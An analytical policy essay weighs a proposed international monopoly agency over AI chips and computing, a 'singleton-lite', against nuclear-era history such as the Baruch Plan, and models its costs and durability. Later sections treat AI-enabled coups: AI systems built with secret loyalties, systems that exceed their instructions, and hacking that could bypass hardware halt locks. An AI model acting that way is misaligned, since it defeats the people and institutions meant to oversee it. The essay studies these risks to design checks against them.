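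A singleton-lite might end up in much the same position, holding a few essential plants and licensing nearly everything else. It would feel some of the pressures of 1954 less, because a working worldwide monopoly would have no rival like the Soviet Union. But the pressure from business would be far greater, because the agency would be taking machines from some of the richest companies in the world, and they would want them back. The Commission took over a field with almost no private customers and later had to persuade companies to enter it.

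The American record only partly supports the claim, made by one of Christiano's critics, that nuclear restrictions had achieved little except to hold back civilian technology. The monopoly probably delayed nuclear power by a few years, but so did the shortage of uranium. In 1960, after the law had changed, the Commission still estimated that nuclear power would not compete with coal and oil until about 1968, even in places where those fuels were expensive. The use of isotopes spread quickly while the government controlled the supply.

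A hospital could not make a bomb out of radioactive iodine, but a power reactor produces plutonium, which can be used in one. Computing is more like the reactor, because the chips that train a tumour detector can also train a dangerous model. The agency would therefore find it hard to share computing as freely as the Commission shared isotopes.

### What is at stake now

Chipmakers' sales were nearly $800 billion in 2025, equal to a little under 1% of world GDP. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend more than $600 billion that year on capital investment, mostly for datacenters. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

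A standard textbook model gives a rough idea of what rationing would cost. Suppose that demand for computing falls in a straight line as the price rises, and that each extra unit costs the same to supply. Buyers in a competitive market get a benefit equal to what they would have been willing to pay, minus what they did pay. If the agency supplies only a fraction q of the competitive amount, and the keenest buyers get it, the share of that benefit that disappears is

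(1 − q)²

An agency maximizing profit would choose q = ½. A quarter of the benefit would be lost, half would become the agency's profit, and buyers would keep the remaining quarter. An agency that cut supply to a tenth for safety would destroy 81% of the benefit, whatever it charged.

Nobody knows how large the benefit is. If it were $600 billion a year, halving supply would cost the world $150 billion a year and cutting it to a tenth would cost $486 billion. These losses are large but bearable for a world economy of roughly $120 trillion, and an agency that sold plenty of computing at cost could avoid most of them.

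Slower invention could easily cost more. If the agency slowed the world's growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, output after 20 years would be about 2% lower, which at today's scale is more than $2 trillion a year. The loss might be much bigger if the AI progress that the agency would exist to control would otherwise have sped up research.

### Shortages, refusals and the parallel industry

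The Atomic Energy Commission's foreign customers show how people react when a monopolist turns them away. Nobody abroad could buy its isotopes until September 1947. According to *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* (Creager, 2009), Oak Ridge had 96 unfilled foreign requests by the middle of that year, 73 of them for medical research and treatment. An American scientist back from two European conferences reported that biologists there now put the United States in much the same class as Soviet Russia.

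Once American exports began, buyers had to go through diplomatic channels, report twice a year and let visiting scientists into their laboratories. Britain and Canada soon offered isotopes at similar prices with fewer conditions. Within a year of starting exports, Britain was shipping more abroad than Oak Ridge. Both governments had built their reactors for reasons unrelated to the embargo, but the American restrictions helped them find customers.

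Fuel enrichment is a more worrying case. In 1974 the Commission stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked, and foreign power companies turned to European and Soviet suppliers. The next year Brazil made a deal with West Germany that included enrichment technology. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had already set up an enrichment company, Urenco, partly to avoid depending on American fuel. A.Q. Khan copied its centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor and took them to Pakistan.

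The agency could remove much of the demand for illegal chips by giving people good legal access to computing. Suppose a smuggled or secretly made chip costs the seller $50,000 and the agency seizes half of them before delivery. The seller must then charge about $100,000 for each delivered chip just to break even, and more to make up for the risk of prison. Few people would pay that if they could rent the same computing legally at close to cost. But a hospital might pay it if the agency kept the hospital waiting for a year or refused its request without a good reason.

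Harmless customers like the hospital would make the black market more dangerous. Their money would pay for hidden factories and smuggling routes, and a buyer who wanted to build a weapon could hide among their orders. If nearly everyone could get what they needed from the agency, an illegal order would be rarer and much more suspicious. So the agency would want to keep spare capacity and decide requests quickly, even though it would have more activity to check with more computing in use.

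Some buyers might want computers the agency couldn't see into, even if it supplied cheap and plentiful computing. A company might pay extra to protect its trade secrets. A government that expected the agency to read its military plans might pay many times the market price for its own datacenter.

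## Who founds the agency and who can overrule it

A government that insists on private datacenters may not trust whoever runs the agency. In 2016 one reader raised this worry with Christiano. The reader noted that voters can dismiss a government and amend a constitution, and asked how anyone would remove the agency and what would counterbalance it if it alone had advanced technology.

Christiano replied that democracies also enforce laws and that he was only imagining such an agency. These replies don't settle who would found the agency or who could overrule it. Elections remove a government only because soldiers, police and officials act on the result, and he did not say who would act on a vote against the agency.

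He also did not say who would vote. With one vote per person, India and China together would have about 35% of the votes. With one vote per country, Tuvalu would have as many votes as the United States. The major powers would probably not accept either rule.

A counterweight to the agency probably wouldn't develop by itself, so the founders would have to build one in. An ordinary government faces other governments with similar weapons, and its citizens have much of the same technology. The agency would face people whose technology was years or decades behind, because the agency's job would be to keep it behind.

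### Four routes to a monopoly

How much of a counterweight they built in would depend on who they were.

| Route | Who has to agree | Who could overrule the agency at first | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Most governments, including every major power | The members, under rules they wrote | Agreeing on the rules |
| Joint control by two powers | The United States and China | Either one, by halting the machines | Settling disputes without a halt |
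| One state acting alone | Nobody else | That state's own voters, courts and army | Sabotage or war |
| Gradual growth of rules | Governments and companies, one rule at a time | Whoever controls each rule | Nobody decides on the whole |

Governments tried the treaty route in 1946 for a technology of comparable importance, and the records show fairly clearly where it broke down.

### The Baruch Plan

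In January 1946 the United Nations created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on it. Wu (1972) writes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that the administration hoped Baruch's reputation would reassure senators who feared giving away secrets. Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which he thought would make him a "messenger boy".

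On 14 June he presented a version of his own. It kept the idea of an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity, and added punishments. The speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. possessing or separating bomb material illegally;
3. seizing a plant that the authority owned or licensed;
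4. interfering with the authority's work;
5. running a dangerous project without a licence.

The Security Council would decide on the penalty, which might be war. Under the UN Charter, any of five great powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto the Council's decisions. Baruch wanted no veto over punishment for these offences. He thought there would be no time for debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, he argued, but one that seized the authority's plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

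The Acheson-Lilienthal group unanimously opposed penalties, which they considered unworkable. They saw their plan as a warning system. One of them imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" throwing out the authority's staff and seizing a plant. The ruler would still need about a year to make a bomb, and meanwhile the other countries could go to war with conventional weapons and attack the plant first. Lilienthal accepted that the plan provided only a warning, but he and Acheson thought absolute security was impossible.

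The veto was also an awkward issue for the United States. During the 1945 negotiations over the UN Charter, the United States had supported the veto so that no international body could order American troops into action without U.S. consent.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal on 19 June that put the steps in the opposite order. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out a system of control. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In July he rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

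So each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. The Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of their stock only after the controls were working, and they never said when that would be. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll the same month. It had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union had kept its large army, so the Americans would have lost their main military advantage by giving up the bomb.

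The Soviets asked what guarantee they had that the United States would ever destroy its bombs. Their suspicion had some basis. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. The survey would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States gave up very little, and the Americans could have abandoned the process partway through, losing little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

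In October the Commission's scientific committee reported that it had found no technical reason why control could not work, but this did not improve the political negotiations. Delegates had privately called the ban on vetoes "unrealistic" as early as June, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Time's *The Inflexibles* describes Baruch giving Gromyko three days to agree. On 30 December the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the vote a triumph for the American plan. But the report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

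The two sides were closer on some points than the vote suggests. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote, and the Soviet Union put this into a formal amendment in 1947. He also said he wanted violators punished, according to a United Nations record of a Security Council debate. Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to bargain over majority voting, because discussing what inspectors could decide would have been much less sensitive than discussing the veto.

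More flexible bargaining would probably still have failed. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where his veto applied, according to papers from his archive described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the negotiations fail, and that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

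The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

### What the two disputes would look like for chips

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which may have been a less important dispute than who would disarm first. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only serious punishment was war, and countries could threaten war without the Security Council's permission. A government bold enough to seize a plant would also ignore a vote against it. Countries had no similarly easy way around the question of who would disarm first.

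That question is easier for chips in one respect, because two governments could hand them over in small, equal steps, whereas the United States could not take back nuclear secrets once it had shared them. Suppose the United States starts with 36 million H100-equivalents and China with 5 million, roughly their present shares of a world stock of 50 million. After both have handed over 90%, the United States still has 3.6 million and China 500,000.

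Hidden chips would become a danger near the end of the handover. If China had hidden another 750,000, it would pull ahead of the United States once each side had handed over about 98% of its declared stock, with 850,000 chips to 720,000. The agency would hold far more than either, so American security would depend on the agency's willingness to act against China. The final steps would therefore require a great deal of trust, though governments could agree to the early ones without much.

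Baruch's argument about speed is stronger for computing than it was for uranium. In his scenario, someone who seized a plant would need months to make a bomb with it. A government that seized a running datacenter could start using it the same day, unless the chips had working locks.

### Treaties with more modest aims

The Baruch Plan, an attempt to control the most powerful weapon in the world, was never adopted. A few years later, in 1951, six Western European countries agreed to something less ambitious. They put their coal and steel industries, which had supplied their armies in two world wars, under a common High Authority. Its nine members served six-year terms. A court could annul their decisions, and an assembly could make all of them resign by a two-thirds vote. The treaty expired after fifty years, as planned.

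This comes closer than anything in the 2016 discussion to a working answer to the removal question. In 1959 the High Authority wanted emergency powers to deal with a glut of coal, and the member governments refused. But those governments had kept their armies, and companies still owned the mines and steelworks, so the High Authority could not have forced its members to do anything. A singleton-lite might be able to force its members to comply.

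*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a consortium, MAGIC, that would run the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. Nobody else could train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. Models below that limit but above a second, lower threshold would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. World leaders would have a "kill switch" to stop AI development, and regulators would hold drills to measure how long it took to halt a training run or withdraw a model.

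MAGIC is a singleton-lite for AI research more than for industry, since it could do its work without owning any fabs. Its members would have some protection because they could refuse to supply it with new chips. They would need to act early, though, since the chips it already had would keep working.

In a version with more control over hardware, an international organisation would keep most advanced computers at a few secure sites, and each member government could shut them down on its own. This is close to Christiano's agency, with an added check on the agency's power, but it would also mean that any one member could cause a worldwide shutdown.

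Governments that fear being left out could also build a competitor. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that middle-sized countries pool their chips, data and researchers. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They expect a leading training run in 2028 to cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it about $20.6 billion, which is too much for most countries alone but manageable for a group.

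Such a partnership would prevent a monopoly rather than create one, and it would be a weak founder of a singleton-lite. Five sites planned in the European Union would each have at least 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. Even if each chip counted as two H100s, the sites would have a million H100-equivalents in total, or 2% of the late-2026 world stock. But the partnership might be a useful counterweight in negotiations, because countries with a working alternative can refuse bad terms.

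### Two governments, each able to stop the other

A deal between the United States and China would need far fewer signatures. Under Plan A, the two governments would audit each other's datacenters, and each could disable the other's chips, though a government that did so could expect to lose its own in return.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this describes how the parties could punish each other but not how they would make decisions. In one episode in the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents threaten each other until they reach an agreement. The critique asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Agreements between equals usually exist to narrow what the parties can fight over, and governments would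 be reluctant to expose their economies to each other without such limits.

The critic also thinks the threat would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but governments would have to rely on disputed expert opinion to decide whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country whose economy depended less on AI than its rival's might gain a relative advantage from a shutdown that hurt both, and could start one for reasons unrelated to safety.

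One of Plan A's authors answered that he would welcome a better procedure, and that case-by-case bargaining under full transparency would still be a big improvement on the present. That is probably true, but a singleton-lite has to make binding decisions about everyone's computing, and two governments with no tie-breaker could leave it unable to decide anything.

The two founders could also agree too easily. If both wanted to read other countries' secrets or keep the profits from AI, neither would have a reason to stop the other, and joint control gives nobody else a way to stop them.

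### One state acting alone

A single state could avoid these disputes by seizing the controlled sector before anyone else was ready, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would not let it finish. Its example is an American crash programme for superintelligence in a desert compound. China could see the compound by satellite and would have reason to attack it, because the Americans could either lose control of their AI, which would endanger China, or keep control and dictate terms to China.

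They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with spying and could then escalate:

1. covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often;
2. open cyberattacks on datacenters or their power plants;
3. missile strikes on the same targets;
4. attacks or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

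Burying the datacenters would not solve the problem, in their view. Construction would take three to five times as long and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

The founders of a singleton-lite would be even more exposed than the builders of the desert compound. They would need fabs, equipment makers and chemical suppliers in half a dozen countries, and a rival could damage any of them. Taking control of those sites would also reveal what the founding state was doing.

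The sabotage may not happen. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The Stuxnet computer worm did damage Iranian centrifuges, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Judging by these cases, governments will sabotage weaker countries quietly but hesitate to attack a major power. A state with a large lead might therefore gamble that nobody would stop it, which makes this route dangerous even if it often fails.

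This form of deterrence also conflicts with the agency's purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues want datacenters to stay vulnerable, and even suggest that governments agree not to fortify them, but a singleton-lite has to defend its datacenters against everyone. Its monopoly is not secure while rivals can still disable them, and once rivals cannot, they lose this check on the agency.

### Rule by rule

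In the 2016 exchange, a defender of the idea expected the agency to form gradually. Governments could begin with a register of AI chips, then require licences for large datacenters, add remote off switches, and merge their inspectors into one international body. That body might eventually own the machines it licensed.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) offers some support for starting small, suggesting that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. After the Baruch Plan failed, governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by partial measures.

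The same history is less encouraging for someone who wants a singleton-lite. Nearly seventy years later, the nuclear agency still has no monopoly on enrichment or reactors, because governments wanted its powers limited. Rules on chips might also stop short of a monopoly.

If governments kept adding to the agency's powers, it could become harder to control than one founded by treaty. At a treaty conference, governments have to argue about votes, courts and removal before they hand anything over. When an agency grows gradually, each new power looks small beside the ones it already has, and officials might acquire an off switch for the world's datacenters through a technical standard. But gradual growth also lets governments watch how the agency uses each power before they grant the next. They would benefit most from this if they attached conditions early, while they could still refuse.

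### Deudney's mutual restraint

A theory by Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, fits this problem well. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argued that people's security faces two opposite dangers: anarchy, in which nobody restrains violent neighbours, and hierarchy, in which nobody restrains the ruler. He called the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the parties bind one another so that none can dominate.

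Deudney's main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861, which he called the Philadelphian system. The states gave some powers to a federal government but kept their own militias. The federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers on the eve of the Civil War, so it could not easily have conquered the states. In his theory, who has the weapons matters as much as what the constitution allows.

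The example has a weakness, since the system ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. The system also depended on the states and the federal government having similar weapons, so that militias could resist an army. A singleton-lite would have technology that the rest of the world lacked. For the theory to apply, outsiders would need a way to restrain the agency despite its advantage.

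### Six possible checks

The oldest suggestion is to spread the agency's sites across several territories. The 1946 consultants wanted a "strategic balance" of nuclear plants, so that no country would have a large advantage if the authority collapsed, and Baruch's plan kept this idea. With ten equal sites in ten countries, any one host could seize only a tenth of the chips, but the agency would have ten borders and ten host governments to worry about. Fabs are also harder to spread than datacenters because they are so expensive and so closely tied to their suppliers.

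Several governments could also share the power to halt the machines. The voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose ten governments hold keys, each has a 5% chance of wrongly wanting a halt in a given year, and each has a 60% chance of using its key during a real abuse. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Keys needed for a halt | Chance of a wrongful halt each year | Chance of stopping a real abuse |
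|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 8 of 10 | Practically zero | 17% |

Requiring three keys does well on both counts, while requiring a large majority would rarely stop anything. But real governments do not decide independently. If seven of the ten belonged to one alliance, its leader could block or trigger a halt almost alone. The keys would also need to control the hardware directly, so that the agency's staff could not ignore an order to halt.

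Publishing the agency's algorithms would let outside experts check what its AI systems did, but it would also help anyone with hidden chips, as Plan A's publication rule would. The agency could instead publish less dangerous information, such as the instructions it gave its AI systems, the jobs it refused, and who had used how much computing. Outsiders would learn how the agency was using its power without learning how to copy its AI systems. They would still have to trust somebody to confirm that the agency had published its real instructions.

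Separating production, inspection and force would stop one director from commanding all three. Baruch's plan separated them only partly, with one authority running and inspecting the plants and the Security Council deciding on punishment. A singleton-lite could go further by having one body run fabs and datacenters, another inspect them, and a third command the guards. The separation would offer little protection if one government appointed all three heads, or if the production body supplied the guards' AI weapons and could switch them off.

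Fixed terms could apply to the agency's leaders, as in the coal and steel authority, or to the agency itself. A charter that expired every ten years would force the leaders to ask for renewal. But if governments expected the monopoly to end on a known date, they would prepare to race each other once it did, and the agency could use fear of that race to win renewal whatever its record.

Independent courts could protect customers from unfair refusals and members from illegal orders. They would be most useful for ordinary disputes, which the agency would have little reason to resist persistently. If a ruling threatened the agency's existence, someone would have to enforce it. The founders could give judges some of the halt keys so that the courts would not have to depend on the agency's own guards to obey.

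Nearly all of these protections depend at some point on people following the rules, whether by turning the key, carrying out the ruling or refusing the illegal order.

### When a ruler needs fewer people

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and sent forces against the Russian parliament, but commanders would not storm the building. The coup collapsed within three days.

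In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could fight, plan, spy and administer, a small group might seize or keep power with very little human help. They identify three main risks. Leaders might have AI systems that obey them personally. Someone might build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve an institution. And a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or strategy.

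A singleton-lite would deliberately give one agency exclusive access to powerful computing and manufacturing. This makes a plot from inside the agency more worrying than one in a world with several competing AI developers, where a plotter in one company or government would face others with similar systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several parties access to powerful capabilities, which conflicts with the agency's monopoly.

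The agency would become independent of people gradually. It would need tens of thousands of workers to keep the fabs and their suppliers running until robots could replace them. A strike by these workers would hurt the agency slowly, because existing chips last for years, while a coup might take only days. Guards and datacenter technicians could act more quickly, but there would be far fewer of them, and the agency might automate their jobs earlier.

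The most durable checks would therefore be those that the agency's AI could not carry out or cancel on its behalf. Soldiers from a rival country could surround a site. The halt mechanism could stop the chips unless several governments regularly gave permission to continue. Anyone plotting a coup would then have to replace the agency's staff and also either defeat the hardware or win over foreign governments. These measures would make a coup slower and more visible, though an AI good enough at hacking might bypass the hardware locks.

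### Control of the agency's own AI

Christiano briefly expresses doubt that anyone could run a stable singleton-lite without progress on AI control. This doubt is important because the agency would want AI to search for hidden chips, guard its networks and review millions of requests for computing. An agency that avoided AI might lose to an outsider who used it, but relying on AI it could not control would mean giving the world's most powerful machines to something that might not follow its orders.

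If the agency's AI systems performed a billion tasks a day and exceeded their instructions in one out of ten million, the agency would have a hundred incidents a day. Most might be trivial, but one involving the off switches or the guards could be very serious. Hendrycks and colleagues think existing safeguards are only partly reliable, and that people would probably lose control if they let AI systems develop their own successors at full speed. An agency without competitors would at least be free to go slowly.

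Better control of AI systems would not solve the problem of a coup, and might make it worse. An AI system that reliably does what its operator wants is safer than one that doesn't, but it will also help a corrupt director more reliably than human officers would. The agency would need AI systems that obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, and outsiders would need to be able to test that they do. Serious tests for hidden loyalties would require access to the models and powerful computers to run them on. Member governments would have to either test the models on the agency's own machines, which the agency might tamper with, or keep some powerful computers of their own.

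## How it compares with a full singleton in scope and stability

If member governments kept some powerful computers to check on the agency, its monopoly would be incomplete. If they gave them all up, the agency might be hard to distinguish from a full singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

| Area | What a full singleton could control | What a singleton-lite would control |
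|---|---|---|
| Taxation | All of it | None, though it sets the price of computing |
| Territory | Who holds what, everywhere | Its own sites |
| Armed force | No army could resist it | Guards, and perhaps strikes on illegal plants |
| Law | Any law | Rules for the controlled sector |
| Research | Any subject | Its own work on chips and AI, and perhaps bans on a few subjects |
| Computing | All of it | All powerful machines |
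| Manufacturing | All of it | Fabs, their tools and some of their materials |
| Daily life | Anything, though it might choose not to interfere | Only what depends on its machines |

Some of these limits would be hard to keep. Modern missiles, aircraft and drones contain chips, so the agency would decide which armies could replace theirs. A monopoly price on computing also works much like a tax. If computing were worth $600 billion a year to its buyers in a competitive market, an agency that maximised its profit would collect about $300 billion of that, compared with the United Nations' regular budget of under $4 billion.

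The agency could influence politics without passing a law, for example by denying a newspaper computing power. It would have much less say over things that need little computing, such as land ownership, marriage and religion.

### Four problems Bostrom wanted solved

Bostrom listed four global problems that a singleton might solve but a world of independent powers might not: arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality and harmful evolutionary pressures.

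A singleton-lite would be most effective against arms races. Outsiders could not race to build powerful AI without powerful computers, nor could they race to build any later weapon that needed the agency's factories. But nuclear weapons predate any plausible cutoff date, so the agency would have no authority to stop the United States and Russia from continuing to build warheads.

A singleton-lite would only partly solve the problem of a space race. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which rival colonists spread outward as fast as they can and use up resources that everyone could have shared. Travel between stars would probably require AI and manufacturing that the agency controls, so the agency could delay such a race. But it could not divide up the planets. Travel within the solar system may not even need the controlled technology, since people reached the Moon in 1969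 with computers far weaker than a phone. A settlement on Mars that learned to make its own chips would be months away from the nearest inspector. The agency would therefore want to control rocket launches, which would take it well outside the controlled sector.

Bostrom worried about the inequality that arises when one state or small group gets a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. A singleton-lite would keep outsiders from getting such a lead by giving one to the agency. Whether this would be an improvement depends on who controlled the agency and how it shared the benefits. The agency could offer everyone computing at the same price, but it could not tax the rich or redistribute land.

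A singleton-lite would do least about evolutionary pressures. Bostrom worried that competition might favour whoever reproduces or expands fastest, even if they gave up most of what makes life worthwhile. A full singleton could change which traits and behaviour succeed. A singleton-lite could stop AI systems from competing to copy themselves, because it would own the computers they need, but competition between companies, cultures and countries would continue as before.

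### Strong enough to win but not to rule

A secure monopoly requires an agency that can defeat anyone who challenges the monopoly, including the largest governments. An agency that could defeat China or the United States over a chip factory could presumably also defeat them over taxes or borders. Bostrom defined a singleton by what it is able to do, so this agency would be a full singleton that left most things alone. If some group of governments could defeat the agency, its monopoly would last only as long as they tolerated it.

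One reply is Christiano's comparison with the modern state. A democracy's army could crush any group of citizens, yet the country's leaders leave office when they lose elections. Overwhelming power can therefore coexist with real limits, and in some countries it has for centuries. But restraint often fails. Between 1950 and 2010, there were about 450 coup attempts worldwide, and roughly half succeeded.

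States also face outside pressures that the agency would not. Bostrom points out that a badly run country may fall behind its rivals, lose people to emigration or be invaded. Foreign inventions reach it, and reformers can point to better-run neighbours. Under a singleton-lite, these pressures would still help people whose own government was bad, but they would do little against a bad agency, because no rival could overtake it and nobody could emigrate beyond its reach.

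A second reply is that destroying things is much easier than governing people. American forces spent twenty years in Afghanistan able to destroy almost any large building, but failed to create a government that lasted. Similarly, an agency might be able to bomb every illegal fab and still have no way to collect income tax from a billion people. This is a good reason to doubt that it could run daily life. But it could leave tax collection to local rulers and demand tribute from them, as empires have often done, and back its demands by threatening to bomb them or withhold chips.

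I find a third reply more convincing, in which the agency itself stays fairly weak and its members supply the force.

No single government could break the monopoly, because the others would unite against it. The agency could not turn against its members either, because they would support it only for the one purpose they agreed on, and would probably not agree to let it tax them or move their borders. Because the agency depends on their support, the monopoly could end whenever a major power changed sides.

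The dilemma is therefore a serious objection to a singleton-lite meant to last forever, but some risk of failure is acceptable in one meant to last thirty years, provided the annual risk is low.

### Leakage and expansion

A singleton-lite can end in two ways. One is leakage, in which outsiders rebuild the controlled technology, hide it or find a way to do without it. The other is expansion, in which the agency extends its power until it becomes a full singleton.

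Better algorithms are a major cause of leakage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, considered how long a rogue AI project would take to catch up with a leading project that paused. He used an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. A rogue project with 10% of the leader's computing power would then catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Under Ho's more recent estimate of a tenfold improvement each year, the first would catch up in one year and the second in two. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a real pause, and an agency that kept improving its own AI would stay ahead for longer.

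Leakage also happens when a government decides to leave an agreement. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal whether a country has broken an agreement but cannot give it a reason to stay as technology, leaders and the balance of power change.

The agency may begin to expand its powers as a reasonable response to leakage. If secret research is the problem, it will want to watch researchers. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was doing such research would require surveillance much more frightening than controls on chips. Money and emergencies would also encourage expansion. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A's privacy rules a "completely detachable part of the plan", and the limits on a singleton-lite would also be easy to remove, since its fabs and datacenters would work just as well without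 them.

A simple model shows how the two endings interact. Let L be the chance of leakage in a given year and E the chance of expansion, and suppose that both stay constant. Then the chance that the singleton-lite survives for t years is approximately

e⁻⁽ᴸ⁺ᴱ⁾ᵗ

Suppose that each year a singleton-lite has a constant rate E of becoming a full singleton and a constant rate L of ending in some other way. It then lasts 1 / (L + E) years on average, and the chance that it ends by becoming a full singleton is E / (L + E).

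Suppose L is 2% and E is 1%. The singleton-lite lasts 33 years on average and has about a 22% chance of surviving for 50. One time in three it ends as a full singleton. These rates are only illustrative, and the agency's own policies would change them:

| Policy | Leakage per year | Expansion per year | Average life | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of ending as a full singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
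| Starting point | 2% | 1% | 33 years | 22% | 33% |
| Watch researchers and build up its own forces | 1% | 2% | 33 years | 22% | 67% |
| Give several governments off switches | 3% | 0.5% | 29 years | 17% | 14% |
| Sell plentiful computing at cost | 1.5% | 1% | 40 years | 29% | 40% |

Watching researchers halves leakage in this example, but it doesn't make the singleton-lite last longer, and the singleton-lite is twice as likely to end as a full singleton. Off switches make the agency easier to restrain, but a government could also use one to disable the agency before seizing its sites.

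Selling plentiful computing raises the chance that the agency ends as a full singleton from 33% to 40%. The sales give the agency no new power, but they weaken the black market, so the agency survives longer and has more time to expand. To prevent that increase, the agency would have to reduce expansion at least in proportion to leakage.

A singleton-lite would have little control over some causes of failure, such as a discovery by an outside researcher or a new leader in a hostile country. The failure rates would probably also change over time. If leakage started at 2% a year but grew by a tenth annually as algorithms improved, the singleton-lite would have about a 25% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 55% at constant rates.

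### How long agreements have lasted

Arms treaties give some idea of a realistic rate. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. The two governments used its one permitted extension in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that its expiration left the two countries without a limit on such weapons for the first time in decades.

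According to Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, Russia offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better deal that included China. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September. Blinova (2026) writes in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for a Russian state outlet, that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That was a statement of intent and did not limit anyone's weapons.

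Other agreements between rivals have also ended:

| Agreement | In effect | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 |
| START | 1994–2009 | 15 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 |
| Iran nuclear deal, until the US left | 2016–2018 | 2 |

Five endings in 93 years of operation is a rate of about 5% a year. But this list leaves out agreements that have survived. The treaties on outer space, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and chemical weapons have been in force for a combined 197 years. Adding them lowers the rate to 1.7%, close to the model's 2%.

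The lower figure is probably too optimistic for a singleton-lite. A treaty can stay in force while members cheat, as the Soviet Union did with a huge biological weapons programme, but one successful cheat might end the agency's monopoly. The longest-lived treaties also mostly ban things that the major powers were willing to give up, and powerful computers are more like the missiles those powers kept arguing about.

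Plan A's supporters expect the deal to be fragile. Astral Codex Ten calls collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly, and says governments should get what they need from the deal "within a decade or two". Hidden chips might let a secret project win after somewhat more than a decade, and a university's computers might eventually be enough for a dangerous model. Other threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war, would also continue while the world waited for AI that could help with them.

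*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, puts the risk that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens in its first ten years at roughly 50%, equivalent to about 7% a year. It puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal, or being on course to, at around 20%. If the two risks were independent, the deal would have a 40% chance of getting through ten years without either. At that rate, it would last an average of 11 years.

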